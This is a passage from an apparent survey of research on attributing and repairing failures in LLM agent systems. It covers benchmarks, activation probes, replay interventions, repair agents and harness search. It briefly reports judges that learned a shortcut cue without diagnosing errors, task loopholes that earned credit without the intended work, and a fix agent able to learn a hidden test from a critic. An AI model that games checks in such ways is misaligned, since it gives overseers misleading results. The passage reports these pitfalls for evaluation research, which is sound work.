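Models trained on deliberately corrupted runs can learn to detect a side effect of the corruption instead of the error itself. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) demonstrated this on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), each of the benchmark's 12,326 failed runs was made by inserting one error into a successful run. In one of the agent systems covered, the insertion also caused the agent's written reasoning to stop after the faulty step. Choosing the last step with reasoning, regardless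 of its content, therefore found the error 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored 99.7–100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while untrained judges lost at most 9.

AgenTracer's results on Who&When are unlikely to depend on a cue like this, because those failures arose naturally. Its higher scores on data from its own pipeline, such as 57.6% for identifying the failing step on mathematics tasks, deserve more caution.

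### Reading the model's activations

Zheng and colleagues asked whether a model that gives the wrong answer might still contain the information needed for the right one. They used seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, much smaller than the commercial models in the table. As a model reads a transcript, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took the activations at the end of each step in labelled transcripts and trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of them, to tell faulty steps from the rest. On a new transcript, the probe scores every step and picks the one with the highest score as the faulty step.

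The probes found the right step in 36.5–47.6% of generated runs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 11.1–23.8%, depending on the model. On hand-crafted runs, the probes found it in 17.9–28.6% and prompting in 3.6–17.9%. The best probe was right in 30 of the 63 generated runs, compared with 33 for GPT-5.6 Terra's answers.

Zheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between what a model knows and what it says. The experiment shows that a simple formula can extract information about the labelled step from the activations, but not whether the model has worked out what went wrong. The probe learned from labelled examples and the prompted model did not, so the probe could rely on patterns in the labels that are unrelated to diagnosis, such as the position of the step. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) finds that decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early in the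 run, so a probe that had learned to prefer early steps would beat random choice without diagnosing the failure. Comparing the probe with classifiers given only a step's position or its words would help to rule this out.

Xu and Gao made a similar comparison on another benchmark, AFTraj, where the judge must flag an error during the run. A linear probe on Qwen3-8B located 77.8% of the inserted errors but only 30.9% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, answering in words, located 54.5% of the natural ones. A classifier that saw only the current turn's text had the same weakness as the probe, locating 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones.

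A further experiment by Zheng and colleagues supports their interpretation. They identified parts of the model whose attention tended to fall on the faulty step, and other parts that strongly influence the answer. They then took the step that the first group attended to most and fed it into the second group as a signal. This technique, called grafting, raised step accuracy above the best prompting method for every model on both sets of runs, to as much as 38.1% on the generated runs. The models can therefore use this attention information when they answer. But the researchers chose the attention components using labelled examples, so a preference for early steps could carry over here too. Both methods also require access to a model's internals, so people who can only use a model through an API can't apply them.

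### When there is no single right answer

All these scores assume that each failed run has one correct answer. Ma and colleagues tested this by re-examining 29 hand-crafted Who&When runs, and they found the label uncertain in 14. In 9 of the 14, the agents had made several attempts with different strategies, each with its own possible error. In 5, two agents shared the blame. In 7, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step at all. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

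In one run, the agents made four attempts to find information on a website. Step 32, in the first attempt, is labeled as the cause of the failure because the web agent didn't scroll to the bottom of a page as instructed. In the second attempt, the lead agent told the web agent to select a year using a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made mistakes there, so it would be arbitrary to blame only one of them. It also isn't obvious why the first attempt should get the blame when the agents had three more chances to succeed.

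Both models scored much lower on runs where the label was uncertain. GPT-4o's step accuracy was 44% on the 15 runs with clear labels and 24% on the 14 uncertain ones. GPT-5's was 53% and 7%. Uncertain labels may not explain the whole difference, because the clear runs may also be easier. In 5 of the 15, the labelled step is one where a content filter blocked the model and returned an explicit error. Still, when GPT-5 missed the labelled step on the uncertain runs, it may often have named another step that a reasonable person would accept.

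In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that models have a poor reputation for finding the step that caused a failure largely because they are asked for a single answer. The researchers asked three experts to mark every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs, and the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. When the researchers sampled several answers from a model, the answers covered many of the causes the experts had marked. This test is more forgiving, though, because a model that suggests many steps has more chances to match an expert.

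How much annotators disagree depends on the task. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), they agreed almost perfectly on customer-service runs, with a kappa of 0.91 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). On coding runs that averaged about 120 steps, kappa was 0.67. A customer-service agent has a policy to follow, so a breach is usually easy to identify. The objection is strongest for long, open-ended tasks that agents can approach in several ways, such as those in the hand-crafted half of Who&When.

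Zhang and colleagues' three prompting methods got most individual steps wrong. But over all the hand-crafted runs, the agent that each method most often identified as responsible was also the one most often at fault in the human labels. A maintainer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first.

For a single run, the alternative is to test whether changing a step changes the outcome. Ma and colleagues' DoVer system edits a suspected step and reruns the task from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that resamples a step's action and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. To check their own labels, Wang and colleagues corrected the labelled step in 30 randomly chosen runs and let the coding agent continue. All 30 runs succeeded, so correcting that step was enough, although correcting an earlier one might also have worked.

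## Testing a diagnosis by changing the run and repeating it

A diagnosis based only on reading a trace is a hypothesis, but it can be tested. If the invoice team failed because the file agent opened the 2024 table at step 2, making it open the 2025 table should produce the right total. A repair agent can check this by restoring the run to its state before step 2, changing that step and letting the agents continue. Deliberately editing a run and replaying it in this way is called an *intervention*.

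A correct total in the rerun supports the diagnosis, although the agents might have found the right table on a second attempt even without the edit. A wrong total may mean that the diagnosis was false, that the agents ignored the edit, or that they made a new mistake later.

Replaying a run also requires more than a log of its messages. Ma and colleagues could not replay the published Who&When logs, so they ran the tasks again and saved a checkpoint at every step, including each agent's context and the pages it had browsed. Restoring a checkpoint cannot undo a sent email or an issued refund, so these tests belong in a simulated or isolated environment.

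### DoVer's four stages

DoVer works on teams led by an orchestrator, an agent that makes the plan and gives the others their instructions. It has four stages:

1. **Split.** A language model finds the points where the orchestrator made a new plan. Each stretch from one plan to the next is a trial. This handles runs that contain several attempts.
2. **Hypothesize.** For each trial, a model names a suspected agent and step and gives a reason.
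3. **Edit.** A model turns the hypothesis into a new instruction for one of the agents or a change to the plan. It leaves the agents' code and tools alone.
4. **Replay.** DoVer restores the checkpoint, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three replays succeed. Otherwise, a model checks whether the agents carried out the edit and how many milestones of a human solution they reached. If they carried it out in at least two replays and got no more than 20% further, the hypothesis counts as refuted. It counts as partially validated if they got more than 20% further, and as inconclusive in all other cases.

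In one run, the agents had to find the scheduled arrival time of a Florida train. DoVer's hypothesis was that the web agent had failed to find a data file, which it had already opened. The edit told the agent to open the file. It did, and the run failed again, which refuted the hypothesis. In another run, the edit told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article to reach the link it needed. The agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page instead. That result was inconclusive, because the idea may well have been right.

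| Tasks | Edited trials | Replays that succeeded | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus mathematics problems | 198 | 49.0% | n/a | n/a | n/a |

About 18% and 28% of DoVer's replays succeeded on the two kinds of web and file tasks, and 49% succeeded on mathematics. DoVer confirmed or refuted roughly 30–60% of its hypotheses. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The success rates are shares of replays, not of failed tasks. A GAIA task from Who&When had four edited trials on average, and so four chances to succeed. But 73 of the 214 failed mathematics problems got no edit, in some cases because the model wrongly classified the run as error-free.

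### How much a successful replay proves

Some of these successes may be luck, since agents behave differently from one run to the next. As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose that a plain rerun succeeds 20% of the time and a rerun guided by the right diagnosis succeeds 60% of the time. One success then favours the diagnosis by only 0.6 / 0.2, or 3 to 1. Four successes in five reruns are much stronger evidence:

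(5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4) / (5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8) = 0.2592 / 0.0064 ≈ 40 to 1

How convincing a successful rerun is depends on how plausible the diagnosis was beforehand. The best judges as of October 2026 named the right step in a little over a third of Who&When's hand-crafted runs. From a starting probability of one in three, a single success raises the probability that the diagnosis is right to 60%, and four successes in five reruns raise it to 95%. A single failure is also weak evidence. It happens 80% of the time with a useless diagnosis and 40% of the time with the right one, so it only halves the odds that the diagnosis is right.

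Trying several edits makes lucky successes more likely. With the same figures, a useless edit would succeed in at least two of three replays about 10% of the time. If a repair agent tried four useless edits on one run, at least one would have a 36% chance of passing. DoVer validated 15–16% of its hypotheses on the Who&When tasks, so how often those tasks succeed without help matters a great deal.

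Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two kinds of self-criticism, but not with plain reruns. In one, a model criticised and rewrote the final answer, and in the other, the agents received the criticism and worked for one more round. Neither method solved any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks. However, both started from the end of a long failed run, while DoVer went back to an earlier point. Restarting from that point might have helped even without a diagnosis.

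### Studies that include a plain rerun

Canale and Soulis (2026) used the cleanest comparison in *ReplayRCA*. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A model reads a failed run, picks one step and supplies one replacement action. In five replays, the original agent continues on its own after the replacement action. In five placebo replays, it starts from the same point but repeats its original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The simulation discards any free text in the replacement action, so the model can't use it to give the agent the rest of the solution.

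Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, raising the success rate on 62 failed runs by 51.3 percentage points. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, though, and the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. Every model failed to repair the same 5 runs. Forcing a strong model to change the last step, instead of one it chose, lowered its result by 17.1 points, so the choice of step mattered.

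Canale and Soulis chose unusually stubborn failures so that runs would rarely succeed by chance. They began with 78 failures that had occurred in at least two of three attempts at the same task, but still had to drop 16 because the agent succeeded in more than one of five uncorrected replays. In uncorrected replays of the remaining 62, the agent succeeded only 3.5% of the time. The agents were also small models, so the 51-point gain may not carry over to the failures of stronger agents.

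*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from many of the researchers who built PROBE and tests it in a comparison closer to ordinary practice. The test covered 123 failed customer-service tasks, with up to three reruns for each. AgentTether links steps that share data or errors, looks for unusual stretches of the run, and has a model write guidance for the next attempt. It can also watch the rerun and remind the agent of the guidance. Plain reruns succeeded on 53 of the tasks, and reruns with AgentTether succeeded on 85. On the 83 banking tasks, which were the hardest, plain reruns succeeded on 22 and reruns with AgentTether on 49.

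This is good evidence that a diagnosis can add something to a retry, because both methods started from the same failures and had the same number of attempts. Retrying can also rescue many tasks by itself. Its 43% rescue rate over three attempts is what a 17% chance of success on each attempt would produce if all tasks were equally hard. AgentTether uses the benchmark's evidence of what went wrong, which a deployed agent may not have. However, simply telling the agent the evaluator's assessment rescued only 48 tasks, fewer than plain reruns did.

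Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, found a similar advantage with small models. The paper's system checks whether a total that an agent reports follows from the tool results, and whether the agent made every required tool call. If a check fails, the system returns the run to the last step where the agent gathered facts and gives the agent a message. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for resampling without the message. The most effective message named the failed check without supplying the correct values.

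Two other systems have weaker or less direct controls. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), built for agents that operate a computer through its screen, compares a diagnosis with letting the agent continue from where it stopped. *AgentDebugX* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a toolkit whose diagnostic agent reads the whole run, investigates suspicious parts and cross-examines its own conclusions. It repaired 13 of 73 failed GAIA tasks in one rerun, while three self-correction methods repaired between 4 and 6. Its repairs raised the tested agent's overall score from 55.8% to 63.6%, but part of the gain could again come from the second attempt.

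| System | What the comparison run received | Recovered in the comparison | Recovered with a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoVer, GAIA tasks from Who&When | Self-criticism at the end of the run | 0 of 26 tasks | 17.6% of replays |
| AgentDebugX | Self-correction | 4–6 of 73 tasks | 13 of 73 tasks |
| PROBE | The evaluator's feedback | 2.3% | 21.8% |
| CUADebug | The history of the run | 12.5% | 25.7% |
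| Dubey's rollback | Nothing new | 16% | 45% |
| AgentTether, up to three reruns | Nothing new | 43.1% | 69.1% |

The figures in the right-hand column can't be used to rank the systems, because the agents, tasks and numbers of attempts all differ. Success rates for plain reruns vary just as widely. Canale and Soulis cite another 2026 study, by Luan and colleagues, in which unguided reruns repaired 6.9% of failures. A recovery rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate for plain reruns of the same tasks.

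### Why the right diagnosis may not rescue the run

PROBE, the system whose 257 failed runs appeared earlier as a sample of what goes wrong, names the cause far more often than it rescues the run. It has three layers:

- The telemetry layer records model replies, tool calls, errors, test results and changes in the environment, and works out what the agent was trying to do at each step.
- The diagnosis layer looks for anomalies in these records and groups those that concern the same event. A model then writes a diagnosis, which has to start from a concrete piece of evidence such as a failed check.
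- The guidance layer applies fixed rules to decide whether the diagnosis is fit to pass on. The guidance must say what to revisit, what to do there, how to check the result and when to stop.

The guidance for the cloud-service run with the wrong port setting was for the agent to compare the two port numbers, correct any mismatch, repeat the failed registration request, and submit only after that request succeeded.

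Zhao and colleagues gave each failed task one more attempt. PROBE identified the right cause in 168 of the 257 cases (65.37%) but recovered only 56 (21.79%). Identifying the cause only required choosing among six broad categories, such as insufficient validation, which is much easier than saying what to change. Choosing "insufficient validation" every time would have been right in 32% of cases.

| Cause | Runs | Cause named correctly | Recovered |
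|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient validation | 83 | 81 | 21 |
| Tool failure | 47 | 20 | 3 |
| Wrong state or workflow | 42 | 35 | 6 |
| Submission | 35 | 12 | 15 |
| Retries without progress | 26 | 6 | 5 |
| Environment | 24 | 14 | 6 |

Recognizing that an agent has left a workflow in the wrong state is apparently easier than getting the agent to correct it. By contrast, PROBE recovered 15 of the submission failures but named the cause in only 12, so at least three runs succeeded after a wrong diagnosis. The guidance may still have helped, or the second attempt may have succeeded by chance.

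The wording of the guidance matters too. On the cloud-service tasks, PROBE and a trace summary from the monitoring tool LangSmith each identified the cause in 44.9% of cases, but PROBE recovered 30.6% of the runs and the summary 16.3%.

CUADebug's experiments suggest that even an expert diagnosis leaves most runs unrepaired. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had failed 144 tasks within 50 steps. When it continued from step 51, it completed 12.5% of them with no diagnosis, 21.5% with an automatic one, 25.7% with an automatic one that also drew on lessons from earlier failures, and 29.2% with one written by human annotators. Restarting just before the error with the human diagnosis raised this only to 31.9%. Better diagnosis could therefore have added only a few percentage points for this agent, a 2025 model, though a stronger model might make better use of the same advice.

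CUADebug's full version corrected the first critical error in 60 of the 144 cases, but the agent completed only 37 tasks. The paper says that 37 of the 60 runs then met a new critical error and 23 did not. This may be a mistake, because the number of runs said to have met a new error equals the number of completed tasks in nine of the paper's ten test conditions, including this one. Either way, the totals show that correcting the first error often wasn't enough to complete the task.

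One reason is that agents stop following the advice. In 173 reruns that received AgentTether's guidance only at the start, 99% of the agents initially complied. By the fifth tool call, 71% had not broken any of its instructions, and by the thirteenth only about half had not. Adding reminders during the run raised the number of rescued tasks from 74 to 85. But reminders can also interfere with the task. On the banking tasks, they rescued 13 runs that the initial guidance alone had not rescued, but failed to rescue 3 that it had. In those 3, the system intervened about 29 times per task, and the agent sometimes made a new plan instead of taking the necessary action.

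A model that explains failures well may not be good at preventing them. Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs in progress, where each could replace one action just before an irreversible step. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing finished runs but came last as a live supervisor. Unlike in the repair task, it had to act before the outcome of the run was known.

### Rescuing a run without removing the fault

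All the rescues described so far leave the maintained agent unchanged. Inserting the instruction "save the file now" into the run with the missing report would probably rescue that run, but the agent would start its next task with the same fault. An edit to the plan can even avoid the faulty part, for example by sending the agent to another website when its PDF reader is broken.

Several of Ma and colleagues' inconclusive cases failed because the web agent couldn't jump to the bottom of a page or read PDFs properly. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and corrected the PDF handling, DoVer's edits could rescue three tasks that they couldn't before. The new tool remains available for later tasks, while DoVer's edits apply only to the run they were made for.

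A maintainer needs to know whether an error will happen again to decide whether a permanent change is worthwhile. ProbeAgent tests this by changing the task instead of the run. For each failure, a model describes what the agent did wrong, when, under what condition (the suspected trigger) and what it should have done. ProbeAgent then builds *sibling tasks* that keep the trigger but change the subject, data, tools or output format. If the agent forgot to save a report after analysing a spreadsheet, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the answer in a different format.

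The new tasks also need to be checked. A reference solution has to pass and doing nothing has to fail, and another agent looks for loopholes and missing instructions. Over 1,451 rounds of building tasks, 349 candidates failed the first check and the reviewing agent rejected another 638. The most common problem was a shortcut that earned credit without doing the intended work.

The same agent then attempts each sibling, usually three times, and a model judges whether the original error has recurred. The decision rule below uses m, the number of siblings tested, and r, the number in which the error recurred at least once.

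| Verdict | Rule | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | m ≥ 3 and r/m ≥ 2/3 | 20 |
| Weak | m ≥ 3 and 0 < r/m < 2/3 | 26 |
| Task-specific | m ≥ 3 and r = 0 | 48 |
| Unverified | m < 3 | 25 |

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeAgent on 22 combinations of model and harness, using tasks from 10 benchmarks. They collected 1,244 failures and grouped them into 536 descriptions of recurring or distinct errors, such as planning an action without carrying it out. The paper reports on 239 proposed explanations. Of these, 119 reached the sibling tests, and only 20 of those met the rule for agent behaviour. For 48, the error never recurred. A permanent repair for one of these errors might be wasted effort, or the explanation may have named the wrong trigger.

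The rule can count even an occasional error as agent behaviour. If an agent makes a mistake in 20% of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With three siblings, the mistake would then have a 48% chance of counting as agent behaviour and a 13% chance of never appearing. These figures are again illustrative and assume that attempts are independent. A maintainer may find this acceptable, since they would probably want to repair an error that happens one time in five.

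A recurring error also doesn't prove that the suspected trigger causes it. If an agent often forgets to save files, the error would recur across sibling tasks that require a file, so the test would support a diagnosis of long calculations as readily as one of unfamiliar file formats. To separate those explanations, a maintainer would have to run matching tasks without the long calculation or the unfamiliar format and see whether the agent still forgets.

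## Lasting repairs to an agent's code, prompts and tools

To help later tasks, a repair agent has to change something that every new run loads. It can usually make that change in one of several places, each with different risks.

| What the repair changes | Example | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Check a value before a tool receives it | Any task that runs through the same code |
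| Prompt | Add a rule about saving files | Tasks where the new rule conflicts with an old one |
| Tool description | State which date format a search tool accepts | The model's choice between this tool and similar ones |
| Memory | Store a lesson from the failed run | Later tasks, if the lesson is wrong or out of date |
| Workflow | Add an agent that checks the result | Cost, speed and the hand-offs between agents |
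| Model | Switch to a newer one | Prompts and parsers tuned to the old model's habits |

Repairs to harness code are the easiest to check, because a programmer can replace the model with a fixed reply and test what the code does with it. The effect of a new prompt, tool description or stored lesson depends on how the model responds to it, so a maintainer has to run the agent many times to measure that effect.

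### Two repairs for the missing report

Take the agent that added up the invoices correctly but never saved the report, and suppose that the instruction to save it was still in the model's context. One repair adds a line to the prompt: "Before finishing, save any output file the user asked for." The other changes the harness:

1. The model sends a message without a tool call, which would normally end the run.
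2. The harness checks that every file the task requires exists and isn't empty.
3. If a file is missing, the harness sends its name back to the model, and the run continues.
4. After three such refusals, the harness ends the run and reports a failure.

The prompt line is quick to write and works without a list of required files. But it applies to every task, so the agent may save files that nobody wanted.

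The harness check doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but it does require a list of the files the task should produce. A form with a field for the output file can supply this, but if users write requests in their own words, another model has to extract the file name and may get it wrong. The check could then mark a run as failed even though the agent finished the task properly. The check is the better repair when the required files are known in advance. Otherwise, the prompt line is a safer first attempt.

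Lines added to a prompt as small fixes can conflict as they accumulate. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that reads an agent's traces and rewrites its harness over many rounds. On a set of simulated telecom conversations, the system added a "reminder" rule to the agent in each of five consecutive rounds. The agent's compliance score rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as later rules conflicted with earlier ones. A sixth reminder lowered it to 80.7%. The system's reviewing agent had detected that all five earlier changes were of the same kind, but it approved the sixth because its predictions about the earlier ones had mostly come true. The score recovered two rounds later, after the system replaced the reminders with a structural change.

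### How often agents fix bugs in other agents

In *Can Agent Fix Agent Issues?*, Rahardja, Liu and colleagues (2025) built AgentIssue-Bench, the first benchmark for testing whether agents can write working repairs for other agents. They collected 201 resolved GitHub issues from agent projects and spent about 500 person-hours trying to reproduce them, but could reproduce only 50. Coding agents such as SWE-agent correctly resolved between 0.67% and 4.67% of these 50.

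The paper's first version, *Can Agents Fix Agent Issues?* (2025), reported higher figures for the same benchmark, 3.33–12.67% for three coding agents running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. In that version, the agents between them fixed 15 of the 50 issues. Eight of those 15 concerned utilities that any program might have, such as logging and file handling. The agents fixed 2 of the 11 issues in how the harness operates the model, such as handling its output or its context length. The utility and dependency issues often came with an explicit error message, which may be why they were easier.

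*AGENTBUG-SMITH* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the 4.67% with a rate of 40.67% for bugs in ordinary software. That ninefold gap applies to the systems of 2025. By June 2026, an agent running on the open model MiniMax M2.5 had resolved 79.4% of the ordinary bugs in SWE-bench Verified, according to *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026). Newer models are probably better at fixing agents too, but the gap may have narrowed or widened since.

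### Reproducing a bug before repairing it

A repair agent must be able to trigger a bug to tell whether its change had any effect. In AgentIssue-Bench, the researchers wrote a test for each issue by hand. The test had to fail on the faulty version and pass on the developers' fixed version, three times in a row. Many issues did not meet this requirement because the model's output varied between runs, an outside service had changed since the report, or the report was too vague to follow.

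Cheng and colleagues automated the process with a system of agents called AgentBug-Smith. It has three stages:

1. **Find a bug.** The system searches GitHub for agent projects that have at least 50 stars and some existing tests. In these it looks for closed issues linked to an accepted fix. A model discards issues that could occur in any kind of software.
2. **Build an environment.** The system reads the project's dependency files and writes instructions for an isolated copy of the software. An agent corrects the instructions whenever the build fails, then runs a sample of the project's own tests to confirm that the copy works. Requests to outside model providers go to local stand-ins.
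3. **Write a test.** A model reads the issue, the faulty code and the developers' fix. Its test must fail on the faulty version in the way the issue describes and pass on the fixed one. The test may imitate the model's replies and the network, but it has to run the real code that contains the bug.

Sometimes the test and the environment are both wrong and must be corrected together. In the AgentScope framework, a lost connection to a monitoring tool crashed the agent. AgentBug-Smith rewrote its test 25 times without reproducing the bug, partly because the environment kept loading an installed copy of AgentScope instead of the version under test. It succeeded after changing the test and the environment together.

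AgentBug-Smith reproduced 28.0% of 225 bugs with DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 20% with either Kimi K2.5 or GPT-4.1-mini. Two earlier tools designed for ordinary software reproduced at most 13.8%. The researchers inspected the 75 bugs that AgentBug-Smith had reproduced with at least one model and judged 74 of the reproductions valid.

Most failures happened before the test itself could make a difference. With DeepSeek-V3.2, environment problems alone accounted for 128 of the 162 failures, most often because a dependency wouldn't install. Some failures had little to do with the bugs. With Kimi K2.5, a full disk or missing logs accounted for 96 of 179 failures, so a more reliable setup might well reproduce more than 28% of the bugs.

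Replacing the model with a stand-in that sends scripted replies makes tests repeatable, but it also limits which bugs the benchmark can include. A harness that mishandles an empty reply will fail every time the stand-in sends one, but a prompt that leads the real model to omit the report in one run out of five won't produce that failure with the stand-in. The benchmark therefore covers repairs to harness code much better than repairs to prompts.

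### Results on 200 reproducible bugs

Cheng and colleagues used AgentBug-Smith to assemble Live-Harness-Bench, which had 200 bugs in September 2026 and can grow as developers report new ones. About 31% of the bugs involve tools and another 31% involve context and memory. The bugs come from large projects, and half of the developers' fixes changed more than 100 lines. The researchers left out fixes of fewer than 20 lines, which removes some of the easiest cases.

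| Coding agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini | Found the right function | Plausible fix | Correct fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 68.7% | 19.5% | 9.0% |
| OpenHands | 66.0% | 17.5% | 8.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 31.7% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The two better agents found the right function about two thirds of the time, so they more often failed at writing the repair than at finding the place for it. More than half of mini-SWE-agent's plausible fixes were wrong, since it produced 39 that passed the test and only 18 that matched the behaviour of the developers' fix. (A later section explains why a passing test isn't enough.)

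All three agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive model from 2025, so the 9% is a result for that model and doesn't show how often repair agents succeed at the end of 2026.

### A repair guide made from past fixes

Cheng and colleagues also used the same benchmark to teach a repair agent, splitting it into 121 bugs for training and 79 for testing, with no project in both groups. An agent tried to fix each training bug. When it failed, the system checked whether the bug had a recognisable form, such as an empty reply that the code doesn't handle or an argument that one function fails to pass to another. It then added a short instruction to a text file, saying what to look for and what small edit to make. The system rejected any instruction that mentioned a particular project, file or issue, so that the file couldn't just store the answers.

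One of the test bugs came from an agent framework called Strands. When a developer asked for an answer in a fixed data format, Strands left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that should accompany every request, and sent the model only the format and the conversation. Without the guide, mini-SWE-agent typically edited unrelated caching code, rewrote a formatter or produced no fix. With the guide, it looked for a missing argument, found the call to the model and added the system prompt to it, the same edit that the framework's developers had made.

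With the guide, the agent correctly fixed 6 of 79 bugs (7.59%), up from 1 (1.27%), including the one it had fixed without the guide. If the guide made no difference and each of the five changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all five would be gains only one time in 32. The guide probably helped, but five bugs are too few to show by how much. The share of bugs with a plausible fix, meaning one that passed the test, rose from 35.44% to 41.77%, so most plausible fixes were still wrong even with the guide.

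This experiment's baseline is also hard to reconcile with the main results. On all 200 bugs, mini-SWE-agent produced 39 plausible fixes and 18 correct ones. On the 79 test bugs without the guide, it produced 28 plausible fixes and 1 correct one. If both results came from the same runs, the other 121 bugs would have 11 plausible fixes and 17 correct ones, which is impossible because every correct fix is also plausible. The two experiments must have used different runs or settings.

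### A fixing agent and a critic

Islam and colleagues used the fix patterns they had collected from forums and GitHub in a similar way. Their system, SelfHeal, has two agents, a fix agent and a critic. The fix agent receives the faulty code and one sentence about what the user wanted it to do. It can see the names of the 23 fix patterns, read the full rule for any of them, and search the web, except for the site where the bug originally appeared. The critic compares the new code with the old, looks up whether the library functions still work the way the new code uses them, and accepts or rejects the fix with a reason. After a rejection, the fix agent tries again, up to a limit of three rounds. SelfHeal returns the third version even if the critic rejects it.

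The test set was the 37 bugs that give wrong output without an error message. The models were among the best available for coding in December 2025, but others have since surpassed them.

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| SWE-agent | 14 | n/a | n/a |
| SelfHeal | 20 | 22 | 21 |

With Gemini 3 Pro, SelfHeal fixed 19 bugs without the critic and 22 with it. In the three additional cases, the critic rejected a wrong fix and the fix agent then produced a correct one.

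The critic received the code of the test that would decide whether a fix had worked, which a reviewer may not have in practice. The fix agent could therefore learn what the test required from the critic's reasons for rejecting a fix. Removing the critic avoids this problem, and SelfHeal still fixed 19 bugs without it, 6 more than the same model fixed in a single attempt without tools. The rules and the web search seem to account for much of that gain. Even with the critic, SelfHeal fixed only 15 bugs without the rules and 17 without web search.

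Neither agent runs the code, so a fix that looks right but crashes could go unnoticed. Each bug is also confined to a single file that uses one of two popular frameworks, whereas the average project in Live-Harness-Bench has 479 files. SelfHeal's 59% and mini-SWE-agent's 9% are therefore scores on very different tasks.

### Repairing the prompts of IBM's CUGA

*AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people still make the changes. The system has fifteen tools that detect problems and two that look for root causes. Some of the tools check the maintained agent's prompts, before anything has gone wrong, for contradictory instructions or examples that don't follow the stated rules. Others check whether each model reply has the required format and agrees with the information the model received, and whether the action matches the reasoning. At least three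 of the tools are ordinary code, and the rest use a model to judge.

The researchers applied these tools to CUGA, IBM's general-purpose agent for business tasks, which is made up of several agents. The tools raised many alarms, with detection rates of 64–88%, but many of the problems were too minor to make a task fail. Such a long list is of limited use until someone decides which problems matter. The root-cause tools helped with this, and in one case located a failure in a 200-megabyte log.

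Comparing a failed run with a successful one also helped explain failures. The researchers tested this on 26 pairs of runs in which CUGA solved a task with one model and failed it with another. In 12 pairs, a tool that read both runs explained the failure better than a tool that read only the failed one, and in the other 14 the two were about equal. This comparison is easy to make for any task that the maintained agent sometimes solves.

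The team then revised CUGA's prompts. They corrected examples that contradicted the instructions, made variable names consistent, and specified the planning agent's output format more precisely. They tested the changes on 204 tasks in a copy of the software-hosting site GitLab, using models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts and the number of tasks that changed from failure to success or the reverse. The counts of changed tasks appear to come from a slightly different set of revisions than the percentages.

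| Model | Before | After | Newly solved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 52% | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% | 46% | 12 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium | 35% | 42% | 8 | 2 |

The average success rate per attempt rose by only 3 to 4 points. Bjarnason and colleagues found variation of that size when they repeated identical evaluations of coding agents, and Mulian and colleagues don't report a rerun with the old prompts. The task counts are more convincing, especially for GPT-4o, since chance alone would rarely produce ten gains and one loss. Still, every model also lost at least one task it had solved before, even though the edits mostly just made the prompts more consistent.

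CUGA's developers also changed its code to handle replies that the smaller models kept formatting incorrectly, even when the prompt specified the format. The harness now tries several ways of reading such a reply, from strict to lenient, before it gives up.

### Searching for a better score

All these repairs start from something that went wrong. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, start from a score and look for a harness that raises it. For a fixed model, the goal is the harness H* with the highest expected score r over tasks x and the runs τ that the harness produces on them:

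H* = arg max over H of E[ r(τ, x) ]

A coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, searches for new harnesses. It has a folder with the code, scores and full traces of every harness tried so far. It chooses which files to read, a median of 82 per round in the most demanding setting, and writes new candidates. The system runs each candidate on a set of search tasks and adds the results to the folder. A typical search covers about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds, and the best ones are then evaluated on test tasks that the coding agent has never seen.

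In a text-classification experiment, the coding agent produced much more accurate candidates when it could read the traces. The median candidate's accuracy was 50.0% with the traces, 34.9% with scores and written summaries, and 34.6% with scores alone. A summary may leave out the detail that connects a failure to an earlier decision in the harness.

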